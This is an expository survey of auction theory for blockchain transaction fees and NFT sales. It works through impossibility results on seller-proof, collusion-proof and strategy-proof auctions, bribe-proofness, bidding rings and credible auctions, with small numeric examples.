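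They prove that if truthful bidding is a dominant strategy and no side deal is profitable, no bidder ever pays the seller a positive amount. Like Chung and Shi, they find a bidder whose bid affects the seller's revenue, set that bidder's value just below the price of winning, and have the seller cover the small loss from winning. The contract must therefore remove every payment in full.

The definition of a side deal covers groups of any size, including the seller and all the bidders together. Suppose A values the item at 10, wins a second-price auction and pays 8, all of which the contract removes. A gains 2, and nobody else gains anything. If the seller and all the bidders instead agree that only A will bid, and will bid zero, A gets the item for free. The group then gains 10 instead of 2, and A can pay the others for staying away. Any removed payment gives the group a reason to make such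 a deal, so the contract cannot remove anything. Since it also cannot pass anything on to the seller, nobody pays at all.

This differs from Chung and Shi's conclusion that the item is never sold, because in the model of Milionis and colleagues the contract always awards the NFT to someone. The contract could guard against deals with a single bidder by giving the NFT to the first person to bid, whatever the amount. But larger groups could defeat this rule. If the first bidder valued the NFT at 8 and the second at 10, the second could pay the first 9 to stay away.

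### Revenue on average, and a flat fee for the seller

Both of these results require that no deal can be profitable, whatever the bids. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) requires only that no deal between the seller and one bidder can be profitable on average. In its model, each bidder's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, which the seller knows. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy, and the seller, acting alone, still does best on average by following the rules. The model also allows the seller to receive money from outside the auction.

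The seller's expected revenue does not depend on the number of bidders, and it does not change when the seller learns any one bidder's bid. The proof begins like the one for lotteries, except that the chance of winning, the payment and the revenue are now averages over the other bidders' values. Both the bidder and the seller-bidder pair must obey the payment identity on average, so expected revenue is the same whatever this one bidder bids, including zero.

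Let Rₙ be the expected revenue with n bidders, and suppose that one of them values the item at zero. If the seller and this bidder agreed to leave out the bid, the seller would expect to earn Rₙ₋₁. Since no such deal can be profitable, Rₙ is at least Rₙ₋₁. Now suppose that there are only n − 1 real bidders. The seller could add a fake bid of zero at no cost, and would then expect to earn Rₙ. Since the seller cannot profit by cheating alone either, Rₙ₋₁ is at least Rₙ, so the two are equal. Expected revenue is therefore the same for any number of bidders, including none.

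If the seller's only income is what the bidders pay, revenue must be zero, because an auction with no bidders earns nothing. An outsider can pay the seller a flat fee, but the fee must be the same on average however many people bid, even if nobody does. A fixed reward for producing a block meets this condition, but a fee taken from the winner's payment does not, because there is no winner when nobody bids.

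The argument uses seller-proofness to compare different numbers of bidders. Suppose an outsider pays the seller 1 for each bid entered, whatever its size. No bidder can raise the seller's revenue by changing the amount of a bid, so the first half of the argument does not rule this out. But the seller can add any number of fake bids of zero and collect 1 for each. Chung and Shi do not need this step, because without outside money, revenue is zero whenever all bids are zero, however many there are.

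A flat fee would not get the item sold under Chung and Shi's stricter conditions either, because a seller who receives 3 regardless of the outcome still loses nothing by ignoring D's bid in favour of E's.

Revenue can be constant on average and still vary from one list of bids to the next. For example, a seller with two bidders might receive 4 when both values are on the same side of the median and 2 when they are on opposite sides. Because the values are independent, expected revenue is 3 whatever one bidder bids. The first half of the argument does not exclude such a rule, although a seller colluding with one bidder might well exploit it by replacing the other's bid with a suitable fake. Ganesh and colleagues conjecture that revenue must be the same for almost every list of bids, but they leave the proof as an open problem.

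## Does the result depend on how many bidders join the deal?

Chung and Shi's theorem assumes that the seller colludes with one bidder at a time, but a seller could collude with several bidders or all of them. With one item and no lottery, it makes no difference whether the seller colludes with one bidder or several, as long as the definition still protects the bidders outside the deal. A definition that covers only deals joined by every bidder is weaker, and under it a strategy-proof auction can earn money.

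### Two or more partners

An auction is *c-SCP* if no deal between the seller and up to c bidders gives that group more than it would get from honest play, whatever the other bidders do. The group can change its members' bids, leave out anyone's bid and add fake ones. A larger c allows more deals, so (c+1)-SCP is at least as demanding as c-SCP.

With one item and no lottery, being proof against deals between the seller and one bidder is equivalent to being proof against deals with several. Suppose that the seller and bidders B and C have a profitable deal. If B wins under the deal, the group's total is B's value minus the burn. The seller and B could get the same total without C by replacing C's bid with an identical fake one, which loses and costs nothing. If an outsider wins, the group's total is the seller's revenue, which the seller and B could also get by replacing C's bid. Honest bidding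 never leaves C with a loss, so under honest play the seller and B together get no more than all three do. Therefore, if the three gain from a deal, the seller and one of the bidders can gain at least as much.

When more than one item is for sale, a second partner can make collusion profitable. Chung and colleagues describe a "discount auction" with unlimited supply, in which the price halves once more than ten people buy. Suppose the price falls from 10 to 5, the protocol burns every payment, and exactly ten people want to buy, each valuing the item at 20. If the seller adds a fake eleventh buyer, the seller pays 5 and each real buyer saves 5. The seller and one buyer together break even, while the seller and two buyers together gain 5.

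Beyond two bidders, the number who join the deal makes no difference. In *A Small Collusion is All You Need*, Gafni proves that an auction that resists every deal between the seller and two bidders also resists deals with any number of bidders. The theorem requires consistent tie-breaking, meaning that when a loser changes their bid and still loses, a bidder whose utility is zero either way must not switch between winning and losing. A second-price auction that breaks ties by bidders' positions on a list meets this condition.

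The proof starts from a profitable deal with many bidders and cuts it down.

1. It rearranges the deal so that the colluders stay in the same order, from highest bid to lowest. This never hurts the group, because any winning places then go to the members who value them most.
2. It splits the deal into steps in which one bidder at a time changes a bid. Bidders who raise their bids and end up winning move first, then those who lower their bids, then those who raise their bids but still lose. In this order, the gains from the steps add up properly, so at least one step must be profitable for the group.
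3. That step has one bidder who moves and perhaps several who benefit. If the mover loses 10 and three others gain 4 each, the group is ahead by 2, but no single beneficiary can compensate the mover. The proof therefore breaks the move into smaller changes until it finds one that costs the mover less than it brings to one beneficiary.

The seller, the mover and that beneficiary then have a profitable deal. The bidders' values in this deal may differ from those in the original, because the proof treats the bids at an intermediate stage as true values. The theorem therefore shows that an auction vulnerable to large deals is also vulnerable to small ones for some bidder values, but not that every large deal contains a small one.

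### When everyone joins

If the seller and every bidder join the deal, all payments between them cancel out. With one item and no lottery, their total payoff is the winner's value minus the amount burned. They can raise it only by getting the item to someone who values it more or by burning less.

An auction is *global SCP* if honest play always maximises this total. Roughgarden's original condition, *OCA-proofness* (for "off-chain agreement"), is looser. It requires only that some fixed bidding rule maximises the total when every bidder uses it and the seller selects bids honestly. The rule must have each bidder submit a single bid that depends only on their own value, but it need not be the rule the auction's designers recommend. Roughgarden wanted a condition that could also apply to first-price auctions, in which people do not bid their values.

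An auction that is c-SCP for every c is also global SCP, because the whole group is one of the groups covered. If honest bidders submit one bid each, global SCP implies OCA-proofness, because the honest rule can serve as the fixed rule. The discount auction shows that with many items, 1-SCP alone implies neither global SCP nor OCA-proofness. With one item and no lottery, 1-SCP implies both, by the argument about B and C above.

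The reverse implications do not hold. Gafni and Yaish show this with a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. Let three bidders value the item at 1, 1/2 and 1/4. If all bid truthfully, the top bidder wins and pays 1/4, so the seller and the middle bidder have a joint payoff of 1/4. If the middle bidder bids 2 instead, that bidder wins and still pays 1/4, and the joint payoff rises to 1/2. The auction is therefore not 1-SCP. But the total for everyone falls from 1 to 1/2, so the whole group would never agree to this. The auction is OCA-proof because truthful bidding gives the item to the person who values it most and burns none of the payment, which maximizes the group's total.

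The third-price auction is not strategy-proof, because the middle bidder could have made the same move without the seller. The second-price auction is both strategy-proof and global SCP. When B raises its bid to 9.99, the deal only moves money from A to the seller and B, so their combined payoff stays at 10. The seller still earns 8 when everyone bids honestly.

Among the earlier formats, the second-price auction with a burned reserve also fails 1-SCP but passes the test for the whole group. The posted-price auctions fail both tests. If the seller keeps the price, a rebate to a lone C raises the total from 0 to 3. If the protocol burns the price, the group gains by making sure that A buys rather than B. A second-price auction that burns the whole payment also fails the whole-group test, because B and C can save A the price by not bidding.

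An auction can therefore be strategy-proof, resist collusion, and earn revenue if only deals among all the parties count. However, the second-price auction is not seller-proof. Chung and Shi did not need seller-proofness, but an impossibility result under the weaker definitions of collusion needs it.

### Adding seller-proofness

Gafni and Yaish begin with a single bidder. The seller and this bidder are the whole group, so the earlier argument for a pair applies unchanged, and the seller earns nothing.

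With several bidders, this argument fails. The total in a second-price auction is the highest value, whoever holds it, so the group no longer behaves like one bidder with a fixed value. If there is no lottery, the result still follows from seller-proofness. Suppose the seller earns something when A bids 10 and two others bid 8 and 3. If A were the only bidder, the seller could enter 8 and 3 as fake bids, which would lose and cost nothing, and earn the same amount. But the seller must earn zero from a lone bidder who bids honestly, so the auction is not seller-proof.

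Gafni and Yaish also work out exactly which one-item auctions without a lottery satisfy each pair of conditions. Their version of OCA-proofness, which they call 1-OCA-proofness, assumes the bidders' honest rule is to bid their values, and it has to hold only against deals in which at most one bidder submits a false bid.

Take a lone bidder again, and let r be the point above which bids start to win, say 5.

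- Every bid above 5 must win. If a bid of 9 lost while a bid of 6 won, a bidder with a value of 9 could bid 6. The protocol would burn at most 6, leaving the seller and bidder with at least 3 instead of nothing.
- The burn must be the same for every winning bid, or the pair would choose the bid with the smallest burn.
- The burn must be exactly 5. A smaller burn would bring back the rebate deal, and with a burn of 6, someone bidding 5.5 would win and have to pay more than their bid.

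The same burn applies when there are rivals. If the burn were higher, the seller and the winner could drop the rivals' bids. If it were lower, the seller could fake those bids when facing a lone bidder. The item must also go to the highest bidder. If B won against A, the total would be 8 − 5 = 3, but dropping every bid except A's would give 10 − 5 = 5.

So a 1-OCA-proof auction sells to the highest bidder if that bid is above r, and burns exactly r. The designer can then choose only how much the winner pays beyond r, all of which goes to the seller.

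If the auction is also strategy-proof, the payment identity implies that the winner pays the threshold bid, which is the larger of r and the second-highest bid. This is the second-price auction with a burned reserve.

If the auction is seller-proof instead, the payment can depend only on the winning bid. Otherwise the seller would replace the losing bids with whichever fake ones made the winner pay most. The payment must be at least r, and it must never fall as the winning bid rises, or the seller would sometimes drop the top bid and sell to the next bidder. For example, the winner could pay their own bid, or 5 plus half the amount by which their bid exceeds 5, in which case A would pay 7.5.

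Suppose the reserve price r is 5 and A bids 10. Strategy-proofness requires A to pay 8 if B bids 8, and 5 if B doesn't bid. Seller-proofness requires A to pay the same in both cases, because A's bid is the same, so no payment rule can satisfy both requirements. The same conflict arises for every finite r, because two bidders could always have values above it. The only auction with all three properties therefore never sells the item.

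### The exception for one named bidder

These results assume that the rules treat all bidders alike. Without that assumption, an auction can offer the item to one named person at a price that is burned. Gafni and Yaish prove that this is the only kind of sale without a lottery that meets the three conditions.

To see why there cannot be two, suppose that A and B can each buy at a price of 5, which the protocol burns. If A's value is 7 and B's is 6, the item must go to A, because a sale to A leaves the group with 2 and a sale to B leaves it with 1. The seller's revenue must still be zero, so A pays 5 even though B is competing. By the payment identity, 5 is the lowest bid with which A wins against B's bid of 6, so A would also win with a value of 5.5. That would leave the group with 0.5, whereas the seller and B could drop A's bid and have 1 between them.

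The auction with one named bidder resists deals between the seller and any number of bidders, and it also meets the c-SCP conditions. The seller can still make fake bids despite the names, since one person can hold many identities on a blockchain.

### More items, and a lottery that the seller runs

At about the same time as Gafni and Yaish, Chung and colleagues independently proved that if an auction with a limited number of items is strategy-proof, seller-proof and global SCP, it never sells anything. Their proof for auctions without a lottery has three steps.

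First, the highest bids must win. If Alice valued an item more than Bob did but lost to him, the two could swap bids and raise the total. Second, the burn can depend only on how many items the auction sells. If two lists of bids led to the same number of sales but different burns, the group would submit the list with the smaller burn.

The last step uses the largest number of items the auction ever sells, say two. When enough people have high values, the auction must sell both, because otherwise the group would copy a list of bids for which it does. Suppose the bids are 20, 18 and 15, and the burn on two sales is 4. Either winner would lose by bidding less than 15, so by the payment identity each pays 15 and the seller keeps 26. If the seller adds a fake bid of 17, each winner pays 17 and the burn is still 4, so the seller keeps 30 and the auction is not seller-proof.

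In an auction with a lottery, the highest bidder may be more likely than the others, but not certain, to win. This makes the proof longer, but for one item it reduces to the following argument.

Suppose A bids 10 and B bids 8. The rules can't give B any chance of winning. In this model the seller chooses which bids go into the block, so when the block has room for only one bid, the seller makes the random draw between A and B. The group can make this draw privately before submitting anything. If it picks A, they carry on as normal. If it picks B, A submits a bid of 8 in B's place. Whenever that bid wins, the item goes to someone who values it 2 more than B does.

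B's bid then doesn't affect the seller's revenue, because the seller could add or remove such a bid for free. It doesn't affect the total either, because the whole group could do the same. A's utility is the total minus the revenue, so A gains the same amount for any bid by B below 10. If B bids 9.99, A would lose with any lower bid, so A pays at least 9.99 when it wins and gains at most 0.01. B's bid can be as close to 10 as we like, so A must gain nothing, even when B is absent.

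A lone bidder therefore gains nothing, whatever their value. If a lone bid of 10 could win, someone with a value of 20 would gain by bidding 10, since they would pay at most 10 on winning. So a lone bid of 10 never wins, and the same reasoning applies to every other lone bid. Now suppose that one of the bids on some longer list has a chance of winning. A lone bidder whose value exceeds the sum of all the bids on that list could submit that bid, with fake bids filling the rest of the list. The group would gain, which contradicts global SCP.

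For more than one item, the proof starts with as many equal top bids as there are items, plus one lower bid, and then lowers the equal bids one at a time. The result also covers auctions in which honest bidders do not bid their values. Chung and colleagues show that any such auction with the three properties has a truthful equivalent, whose rules convert each person's value into the bid they would have made.

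### A lottery that nobody can see in advance

The argument that B can have no chance of winning fails if the group must fix its bids before it knows the result of the draw, because the group then can't limit the substitution of A for B to the cases where B would have won. Gafni and Yaish use this version of the model and find limits on what a lottery can achieve rather than a complete impossibility.

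A strategy-proof, seller-proof and OCA-proof auction of one item sells to a lone bidder with probability at most √2 − 1/2, about 0.914. To see why this probability cannot be close to 1, suppose a lone bidder with a value of 10 got the item nearly every time with almost no burn, so that the seller and bidder together gained nearly 10.

When two bidders each value the item at 10, seller-proofness implies that neither can pay more than the total burn. Otherwise, a seller with only one real bidder would profit from faking the other bid. The group's total utility is therefore at most one bidder's utility plus the other's expected value from the item. That expected value is at most 5, because equal bidders have equal chances of winning. The group's total utility must still be nearly 10, or the group would drop one of the bids. Each bidder's utility must therefore be nearly 5, so a bidder who wins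 half the time pays almost nothing. By the payment identity, even a very low bid must then win almost half the time against a bid of 10.

But if the second bidder's value is really 1, this means the bidder with a value of 10 gets the item only about half the time. The total value is then at most about 5.5, and the group would do better to drop the low bid. The exact limit of 0.914 comes from choosing the two values that make this conflict as sharp as possible.

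Gafni and Yaish also show that for some value v, a lone bidder and the seller together get at most 0.842v, whereas a sale that burned nothing would give them v. They also rule out some kinds of lottery. One is any auction in which multiplying all bids by the same factor leaves everyone's chances unchanged. If such an auction burned anything, the group could scale down its bids to reduce the burn. If it burned nothing, a lone bidder would either always get the item for free or never get it, and neither is compatible with the three conditions unless the item is never sold. Another is any auction whose total chance of a sale is the same for every list of bids.

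If the colluders run the draw or can see its result before they bid, these limits don't matter, because the theorem of Chung and colleagues shows that the chance of a sale is then zero. The limits still matter if the draw takes place after the bidding and nobody can predict or influence it. Such a draw is hard to arrange on a blockchain. Gafni and Yaish point out that even participants with a small stake in Ethereum can bias its source of randomness slightly in their own favour, and that using it to choose transactions could make this more profitable.

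With a trustworthy draw, the seller can earn money if the item's value to anyone has an upper limit. In an appendix to *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025) construct auctions that are strategy-proof, seller-proof and global SCP, and that bring in revenue. The paper mainly studies a different requirement, that the seller should not profit from running a private auction on the side.

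Their one-item example fits the case of A, B and C. Suppose no value can exceed 10 and only bids above 7 count. The highest of these bids wins with probability 1/4, the second-highest with probability 1/12, the third-highest with probability 1/24, and so on. These probabilities never add up to more than 1/2. The protocol burns 7 times the total probability of a sale, and the payment identity determines what each bidder pays.

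With bids of 10, 8 and 3, A wins with probability 1/4 and B with probability 1/12. B would have no chance of winning with a bid below 7, so B pays 7/12 on average, or about 0.58. A's chance would drop to 1/12 with a bid below 8 and to zero with a bid below 7, so A pays 7 × 1/12 + 8 × (1/4 − 1/12) on average, or about 1.92. The payments total 2.5, of which the protocol burns about 2.33 and the seller keeps about 0.17.

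The whole group cannot improve on this. Its total is found by multiplying each bidder's chance of winning by the amount by which their value exceeds 7, then adding up the results. The honest rules already make this total as large as possible, because only people with values above 7 take part and those with higher values get better chances.

A fake bid is unprofitable for the seller because it might win and increase the burn. Suppose A is the only bidder and pays 7/4 on average, all of which the protocol burns. If the seller adds a fake bid of 9.99, A's average payment rises by about 0.50. But the fake bid wins with probability 1/12, which adds 7/12, or about 0.58, to the average burn, so the seller loses about 0.08. If A could have a value of 20, a fake bid of 19.99 would raise A's payment by about 2.17 for the same extra burn, and the auction would no longer be seller-proof. Values therefore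 need an upper limit, and in this example the threshold must be more than two thirds of that limit.

The earlier proof fails at the claim that the lower bidder can have no chance of winning. B wins one time in twelve, and the group would like A to win instead but doesn't know in advance when B will win. The limit on values is there only to make fake bids unprofitable and plays no part in this failure.

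The auction does not contradict Chung and Shi's theorem either, because it is not 1-SCP. If B bids 9.99 instead of 8, B's chance of winning and payment stay the same, but A pays the seller about 0.33 more.

Ganesh and colleagues also construct an auction for values without an upper limit, but it needs an unlimited supply. These papers leave open whether such an auction exists for a single item.

### Letting the group bid differently

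The impossibility holds for global SCP, which requires the whole group to do best by bidding honestly. Chung and colleagues show that, when the honest rule is to bid one's value, it also holds for OCA-proofness, which lets the group use a different bidding rule. They then describe several ways around the result. In each auction they construct, the item sells but the seller earns nothing.

The first auction drops truthful bidding. Each person is told to bid 1/(v + 2), which is always below 1. If any bids are below 1, the winner is drawn at random from those bidders, and otherwise the highest bid wins. The winner pays nothing. A bidder acting alone does best to bid below 1, since this guarantees a place in the draw. With A, B and C, the draw gives an average value of 7. But if everyone bids v + 1 instead, all the bids are at least 1, so A wins and the total is 10. The v + 1 rule makes the auction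 OCA-proof, but the auction is not global SCP. Under that rule people bid more than their values, which Roughgarden's definition does not allow, although this is harmless when nobody pays. Chung and colleagues call the auction "somewhat contrived" and use it to show how much depends on the exact definition.

Another way is to let the bidders coordinate. Suppose the auction picks a winner at random from everyone who bids at least 5, and burns the winner's payment of 5. If A and B bid honestly, they are equally likely to win, and the total averages 4. If B agrees to bid zero, A always wins and the total is 5. This arrangement is not a bidding rule in the definition of OCA-proofness, because B's bid depends on A's value. If the definition allowed it, the auction would be OCA-proof.

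A bidder could also signal their value with a second bid. If the price is 5, someone with a value v above 5 would bid 5 and 5/v. A bids 5 and 0.5, B bids 5 and 0.625, and C bids nothing. If all the bids fit this pattern, the auction calculates the values from the smaller bids and sells to A for 5, which the protocol burns. If one extra bid above 5 breaks the pattern, that bid wins. In most other cases, the auction picks a winner at random from the bids above 5. Bidding one's value is still a dominant strategy, but the group can reach its best total by using these pairs of bids.

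The loosest condition that Chung and colleagues propose lets the group bid however it likes, and requires only that the group can reach its highest total payoff while the seller selects bids as the rules prescribe. The random draw with a burned price meets this condition, because B's withdrawal achieves everything the seller could achieve by dropping B's bid. Bidders may still collude, but the seller has no reason to run altered software.

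## Is the trouble collusion among bidders, or the seller's part in it?

Every deal described so far has included the seller. Bidders can also collude among themselves at the seller's expense, and a seller can cheat without help from any bidder. Economists studied both problems long before blockchains existed. Each problem limits what a seller can earn, but neither forces revenue to zero.

Suppose A values the item at 10 in a second-price auction, while B bids 8 and C bids 3. A wins and pays 8. If A gives B 2.5 to stay out, A wins at a price of 3 instead. A's gain rises from 2 to 4.5 and B's from 0 to 2.5, while the seller's revenue falls from 8 to 3. Burning part of the price would not discourage this deal, since A would save just as much.

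### Bribes between bidders

*On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) examines whether an efficient rule can prevent collusion in deciding on a yes-or-no public project. Each person states what the project is worth to them, which may be negative, and the government goes ahead if the total is at least zero. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy only if payments follow a particular formula, and the second-price auction is the one-item version of that scheme. Green and Laffont prove that every scheme using this formula lets some group of any given size, from two people up to one short of the whole population, gain by lying together.

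In one example, three people value a government project at −3, 1 and 1. If they report these values honestly, the total is −1 and the government rejects it. If the two supporters each say 3, the project goes ahead. Neither pays, because people pay only when their statement changes the decision, and either supporter's 3 is enough to offset the −3. Each of them gains 1. The lie is risky if they don't know what the opponent will say. Had the opponent said −5, each supporter would have changed the decision and paid 2 for a project worth 1 to them.

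Green and Laffont also found that collusion is less of a danger in large populations. If values follow a normal distribution and colluders can only guess what others will say, groups much smaller than the square root of the population can expect almost no gain per member. The deal between A and B also gains less when there are many bidders. If 99 bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 20, the second- and third-highest values are only 0.2 apart on average, so paying the second-highest bidder to stay out saves very little.

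A rule that sometimes makes inefficient decisions might still resist bribes. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, shows that dropping efficiency helps very little. A rule is *bribe-proof* if it is strategy-proof and nobody can profitably pay one other person to misreport. The theorem assumes that

- each person's payoff is their value for the outcome plus the money they receive;
- the range of possible values has no gaps;
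- the briber and the bribed person know each other's values and keep their word.

Under these conditions, nobody's payoff can depend on what anyone else reports. The second-price auction violates this requirement because A gains 2 when B bids 8 but 7 when B bids 3 or less.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof has the same two steps as Chung and Shi's proof of zero revenue, in the opposite order and with A in the seller's place. A's payoff cannot jump as B's report changes, or A would pay B to lie across the jump. It also cannot be higher at a report very close to B's true value than at the true value itself, because B loses nothing by telling a small enough lie. Together these imply that A's payoff is the same whatever B reports.

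Most of Chung and Shi's result follows from Schummer's theorem if the seller is treated as a participant who has no private value and whose payoff is the revenue. The theorem then implies that revenue cannot depend on any bid. Since the seller earns nothing when all bids are zero, the seller never earns anything. Schummer's model does not require payments to balance, so it allows for burning money, and a second version of the theorem covers lotteries.

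Schummer also notes that the theorem holds even if only a fraction of each bribe arrives, so a 90% tax on side payments would not restore the seller's revenue. At a posted price of 5, for example, a bidder with a value of 4.9 loses 0.1 by buying. The seller gains 5 from the sale and can send the bidder 2, of which 0.2 arrives after the tax, enough to cover the loss.

### Posted prices survive

Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, identify the auctions that resist collusion among bidders who can pay each other. If no two bidders can raise their combined utility by lying, then each bidder's chance of winning depends only on their own bid. Without a lottery, each bidder therefore faces a take-it-or-leave-it price that nobody's bid affects. Such an auction also resists collusion by larger groups of any size, because no member's bid can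 help another member.

Their proof uses the small-steps calculation from the argument for zero revenue, but with a partner's gain in place of the change in the seller's revenue.

With one item and no lottery, only one person can have such an offer. If A and B could each buy at 5 regardless of the other's bid, both might want the item. Selling at a posted price to the first to arrive still allows collusion. If B arrives first, B gains 3 by buying, but A would gain 5, so A can pay B more than 3 to stay away. A lottery like the earlier one for ten people can include more bidders, giving A, B and C each a separate one-in-three chance to buy at 5.

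The seller can keep all of this money. An offer to A at 5 earns 5, and the lottery earns 3.33 on average, since A and B would accept and C would not. Requiring an auction to resist collusion among bidders restricts who wins and what they pay, but not where the payments go. The seller's revenue is restricted when the auction must resist collusion that includes the seller.

Posted prices may still earn much less than a seller who knew the demand could. Goldberg and Hartline consider a seller with unlimited copies of an item and buyers whose values lie between 1 and h. For any posted-price rule, there are values at which it earns at most 1/ln h of what the best single price would, or about 22% if h is 100. To prove this, they give all buyers the same random value, which exceeds v with probability 1/v. A price of 10 then sells one time in ten, so it earns 1 per buyer on average, as does every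 other price. A seller who knew the value would earn 1 + ln h per buyer on average. Goldberg and Hartline do better in sales with many winners by requiring only that collusion is almost never profitable, so the seller can set the price from a rounded estimate of demand.

### What a bidding ring knows

Bidders who don't know each other's values have a harder time colluding. If A offers 2.5 to any rival who stays out, someone with no interest in the item can claim to be a rival and collect the money. Schummer describes Jacques Crémer's result that, for yes-or-no decisions, some efficient, strategy-proof rules resist every pair of colluders who must first give each other a reason to be truthful. Groups of three can still beat these rules, though two of the three can then cheat on the arrangement.

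In auctions, bidders' ignorance of each other's values protects the seller less. *Bribing and signaling in second price auctions* studies two bidders with private values, one of whom can offer the other a bribe to stay away. When only one size of bribe is possible, there is an equilibrium with bribes and one without, but the equilibrium without bribes depends on implausible beliefs about what an unexpected offer would mean. The paper concludes that no efficient, strategy-proof auction resists even these simple bribes.

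Larger groups, called bidding rings, can learn their members' values by holding their own auction beforehand. The winner pays the others and becomes the ring's only serious bidder. According to *Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992), a ring that can pay its members and keep newcomers out in effect re-auctions the item among its members. If members cannot pay each other, the best the ring can do is have them all submit the same bid. With a reserve of 5, for instance, A and B could both bid 5 and let the winner be chosen at random. A would gain 2.5 on average and B 1.5, and the seller would receive 5.

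These rings take the auction as given, but a seller who expects a ring can choose a different one. How well that works depends on what the ring knows and can enforce. In models by Che and Kim and by Pavlov, the ring's organiser does not know the members' values, so members must have a reason to join and to report their values truthfully. If anyone refuses to join, everyone bids as they would have without a ring. According to *Efficient Collusion in Optimal Auctions* (Dequiedt, 2006), the seller in these models can sometimes earn as much as if nobody colluded.

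Dequiedt gives the ring more power by letting its organiser order members to stay away from the auction and commit in advance to punishing anyone who refuses to join. With two bidders who each have one of two possible values, the ring acts like a single buyer, even though the organiser starts out knowing neither value. The best the seller can do is set a price as a monopolist would.

Gorelkina (2018), in *Collusion via Information Sharing and Optimal Auctions*, notes that the seller is also reduced to monopoly pricing when ring members know each other's values and the ring can enforce their bids. Gorelkina's model assumes that members commit to sharing information but remain free to disobey the ring's instructions. If they also cannot commit to side payments, the seller can break up the ring at almost no cost, for example by rewarding whistle-blowers. If every member can commit to side payments,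 even moderate information sharing defeats any efficient auction.

A seller facing a ring of colluding bidders can still earn money by setting a monopoly price. Suppose two bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 20. If the bidders are honest, the most profitable auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 10, which earns 8.33 on average. A ring that knows both values acts like a single buyer whose value is the higher of the two. The seller's best price is then about 11.55, which the ring accepts two times in three, so the seller earns 7.70 on average. In this example, the strongest possible ring reduces the seller's revenue by about 8%.

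### A seller who tells each bidder a different story

If bidders cannot see each other, a seller can cheat alone without entering bids in a public record. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) imagine a seller who runs the auction by telephone, speaking to one bidder at a time. Each bidder knows only what the seller tells them, whether they won, and what they paid. The seller can break the rules undetected as long as what each bidder sees could have happened in an honest auction. For example, if a bidder offers 100 in a second-price auction and the seller charges 99, the bidder cannot rule out a rival bid of 99. An auction is *credible* if no such deviation raises the seller's expected revenue.

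A seller-proof auction withstands dropped and fake bids whatever the real bids are. A credible auction must resist cheating only on average, given how likely different bidder values are, but it must do so even when the seller can tell different bidders different lies. Chung and Shi point out that a seller-proof auction need not be credible, because a seller who speaks to the winner in private can misstate the price.

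Akbarpour and Li study auctions that maximise expected revenue when bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, and only the winner pays. Under some regularity conditions, no such auction can be both credible and strategy-proof while taking a single round of sealed bids. Each pair of these properties leads to one familiar format.

| Format, with the best reserve | One sealed round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
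|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Among sealed-bid auctions, credibility conflicts with strategy-proofness for the same reason seller-proofness does. Credibility requires the winner's own bid to set the payment, while strategy-proofness requires the other bids to set it. Bidders could limit the seller's lies by comparing bids afterwards, but if even one bidder keeps quiet, the seller in a second-price auction can still cheat by misreporting that person's bid.

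In an ascending auction, the price starts at the reserve. The seller asks each bidder in turn to accept a slightly higher price or quit, and the last one left pays their current bid. Bidders do best to stay in until the price reaches their value, so the auction is strategy-proof. The seller has less information to exploit because the winner never reveals how much more they would have paid. The seller can invent a rival bid, but the real bidder may then quit and leave the item unsold. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out such invented bids, known as chandelier bids.

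The ascending auction is credible if its reserve price maximizes expected revenue. Whatever undetectable deviation the seller makes, a bidder's best reply is still to stay in until the price reaches their value. So if a deviation raised expected revenue, the seller could have announced it as the rules, and bidders would have behaved the same way. That auction would earn more than the ascending auction with the best reserve, which is impossible because no auction can. The argument fails if the reserve is too low, because the seller would then use chandelier bids (fake bids) to push the price up to the best reserve.

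Cryptography can replace most of the rounds. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) uses the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes. In the first round, each bidder submits a bid that nobody else can read and the bidder cannot change. In the second, the bidders open their envelopes and the rules of a second-price auction with a reserve apply. The seller can no longer choose a fake bid after seeing A's. The seller could still prepare many fake envelopes and open only those below A's bid, so each envelope requires a deposit, which its owner loses if the envelope stays unopened.

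This auction earns the maximum revenue and is strategy-proof and credible if very high values are rare enough. The exact condition is a monotone hazard rate, which the exponential distribution just satisfies. For distributions with somewhat heavier tails, the seller's gain from cheating can be made as small as desired, but not always zero. Ferreira and Weinberg show that the construction does not extend to all the distributions that Akbarpour and Li allow.

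*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises two later extensions. Chitra and colleagues showed that any public broadcast channel can replace the blockchain in this kind of auction. Ganesh and Zhang extended the auction to sales with several winners, provided that the possible sets of winners form a matroid, as they do when any group of up to k bidders can win. The auction is no longer credible beyond matroids.

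### An ally for the dishonest seller

In an ascending auction, the risk of being left with the item deters the seller from cheating. Colluding with a bidder who wants the item reduces that risk.

Suppose A's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and B's value is 8. In an auction without a reserve, B would quit at 8, and A would win and pay 8. When B quits, the seller knows only that A's value is between 8 and 20. A seller acting alone could push the price up to 10 with fake bids. A would stay in with probability 10/12, so the seller would expect 8.33, slightly more than 8. The fake bids help here because the reserve is too low, since the best reserve is 10.

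If the seller and B work together, B can keep bidding until the price reaches 14. A stays in with probability 6/12 and pays 14, which adds 7 to the pair's expected total. Otherwise B gets the item, which is worth 8 to the pair whatever B pays the seller, and this adds 4. Their expected total is 11 instead of 8.

Starting the auction at 10 stops a seller acting alone but not one colluding with B. Suppose A has accepted the opening price, so A's value is between 10 and 20. If B is honest, B stays out and A pays 10. The table shows what the seller expects from holding out for a higher price, alone and with B's help.

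| Price they hold out for | Chance that A pays it | Seller alone | Seller and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 80% | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| 14 | 60% | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| 16 | 40% | 6.4 | 11.2 |

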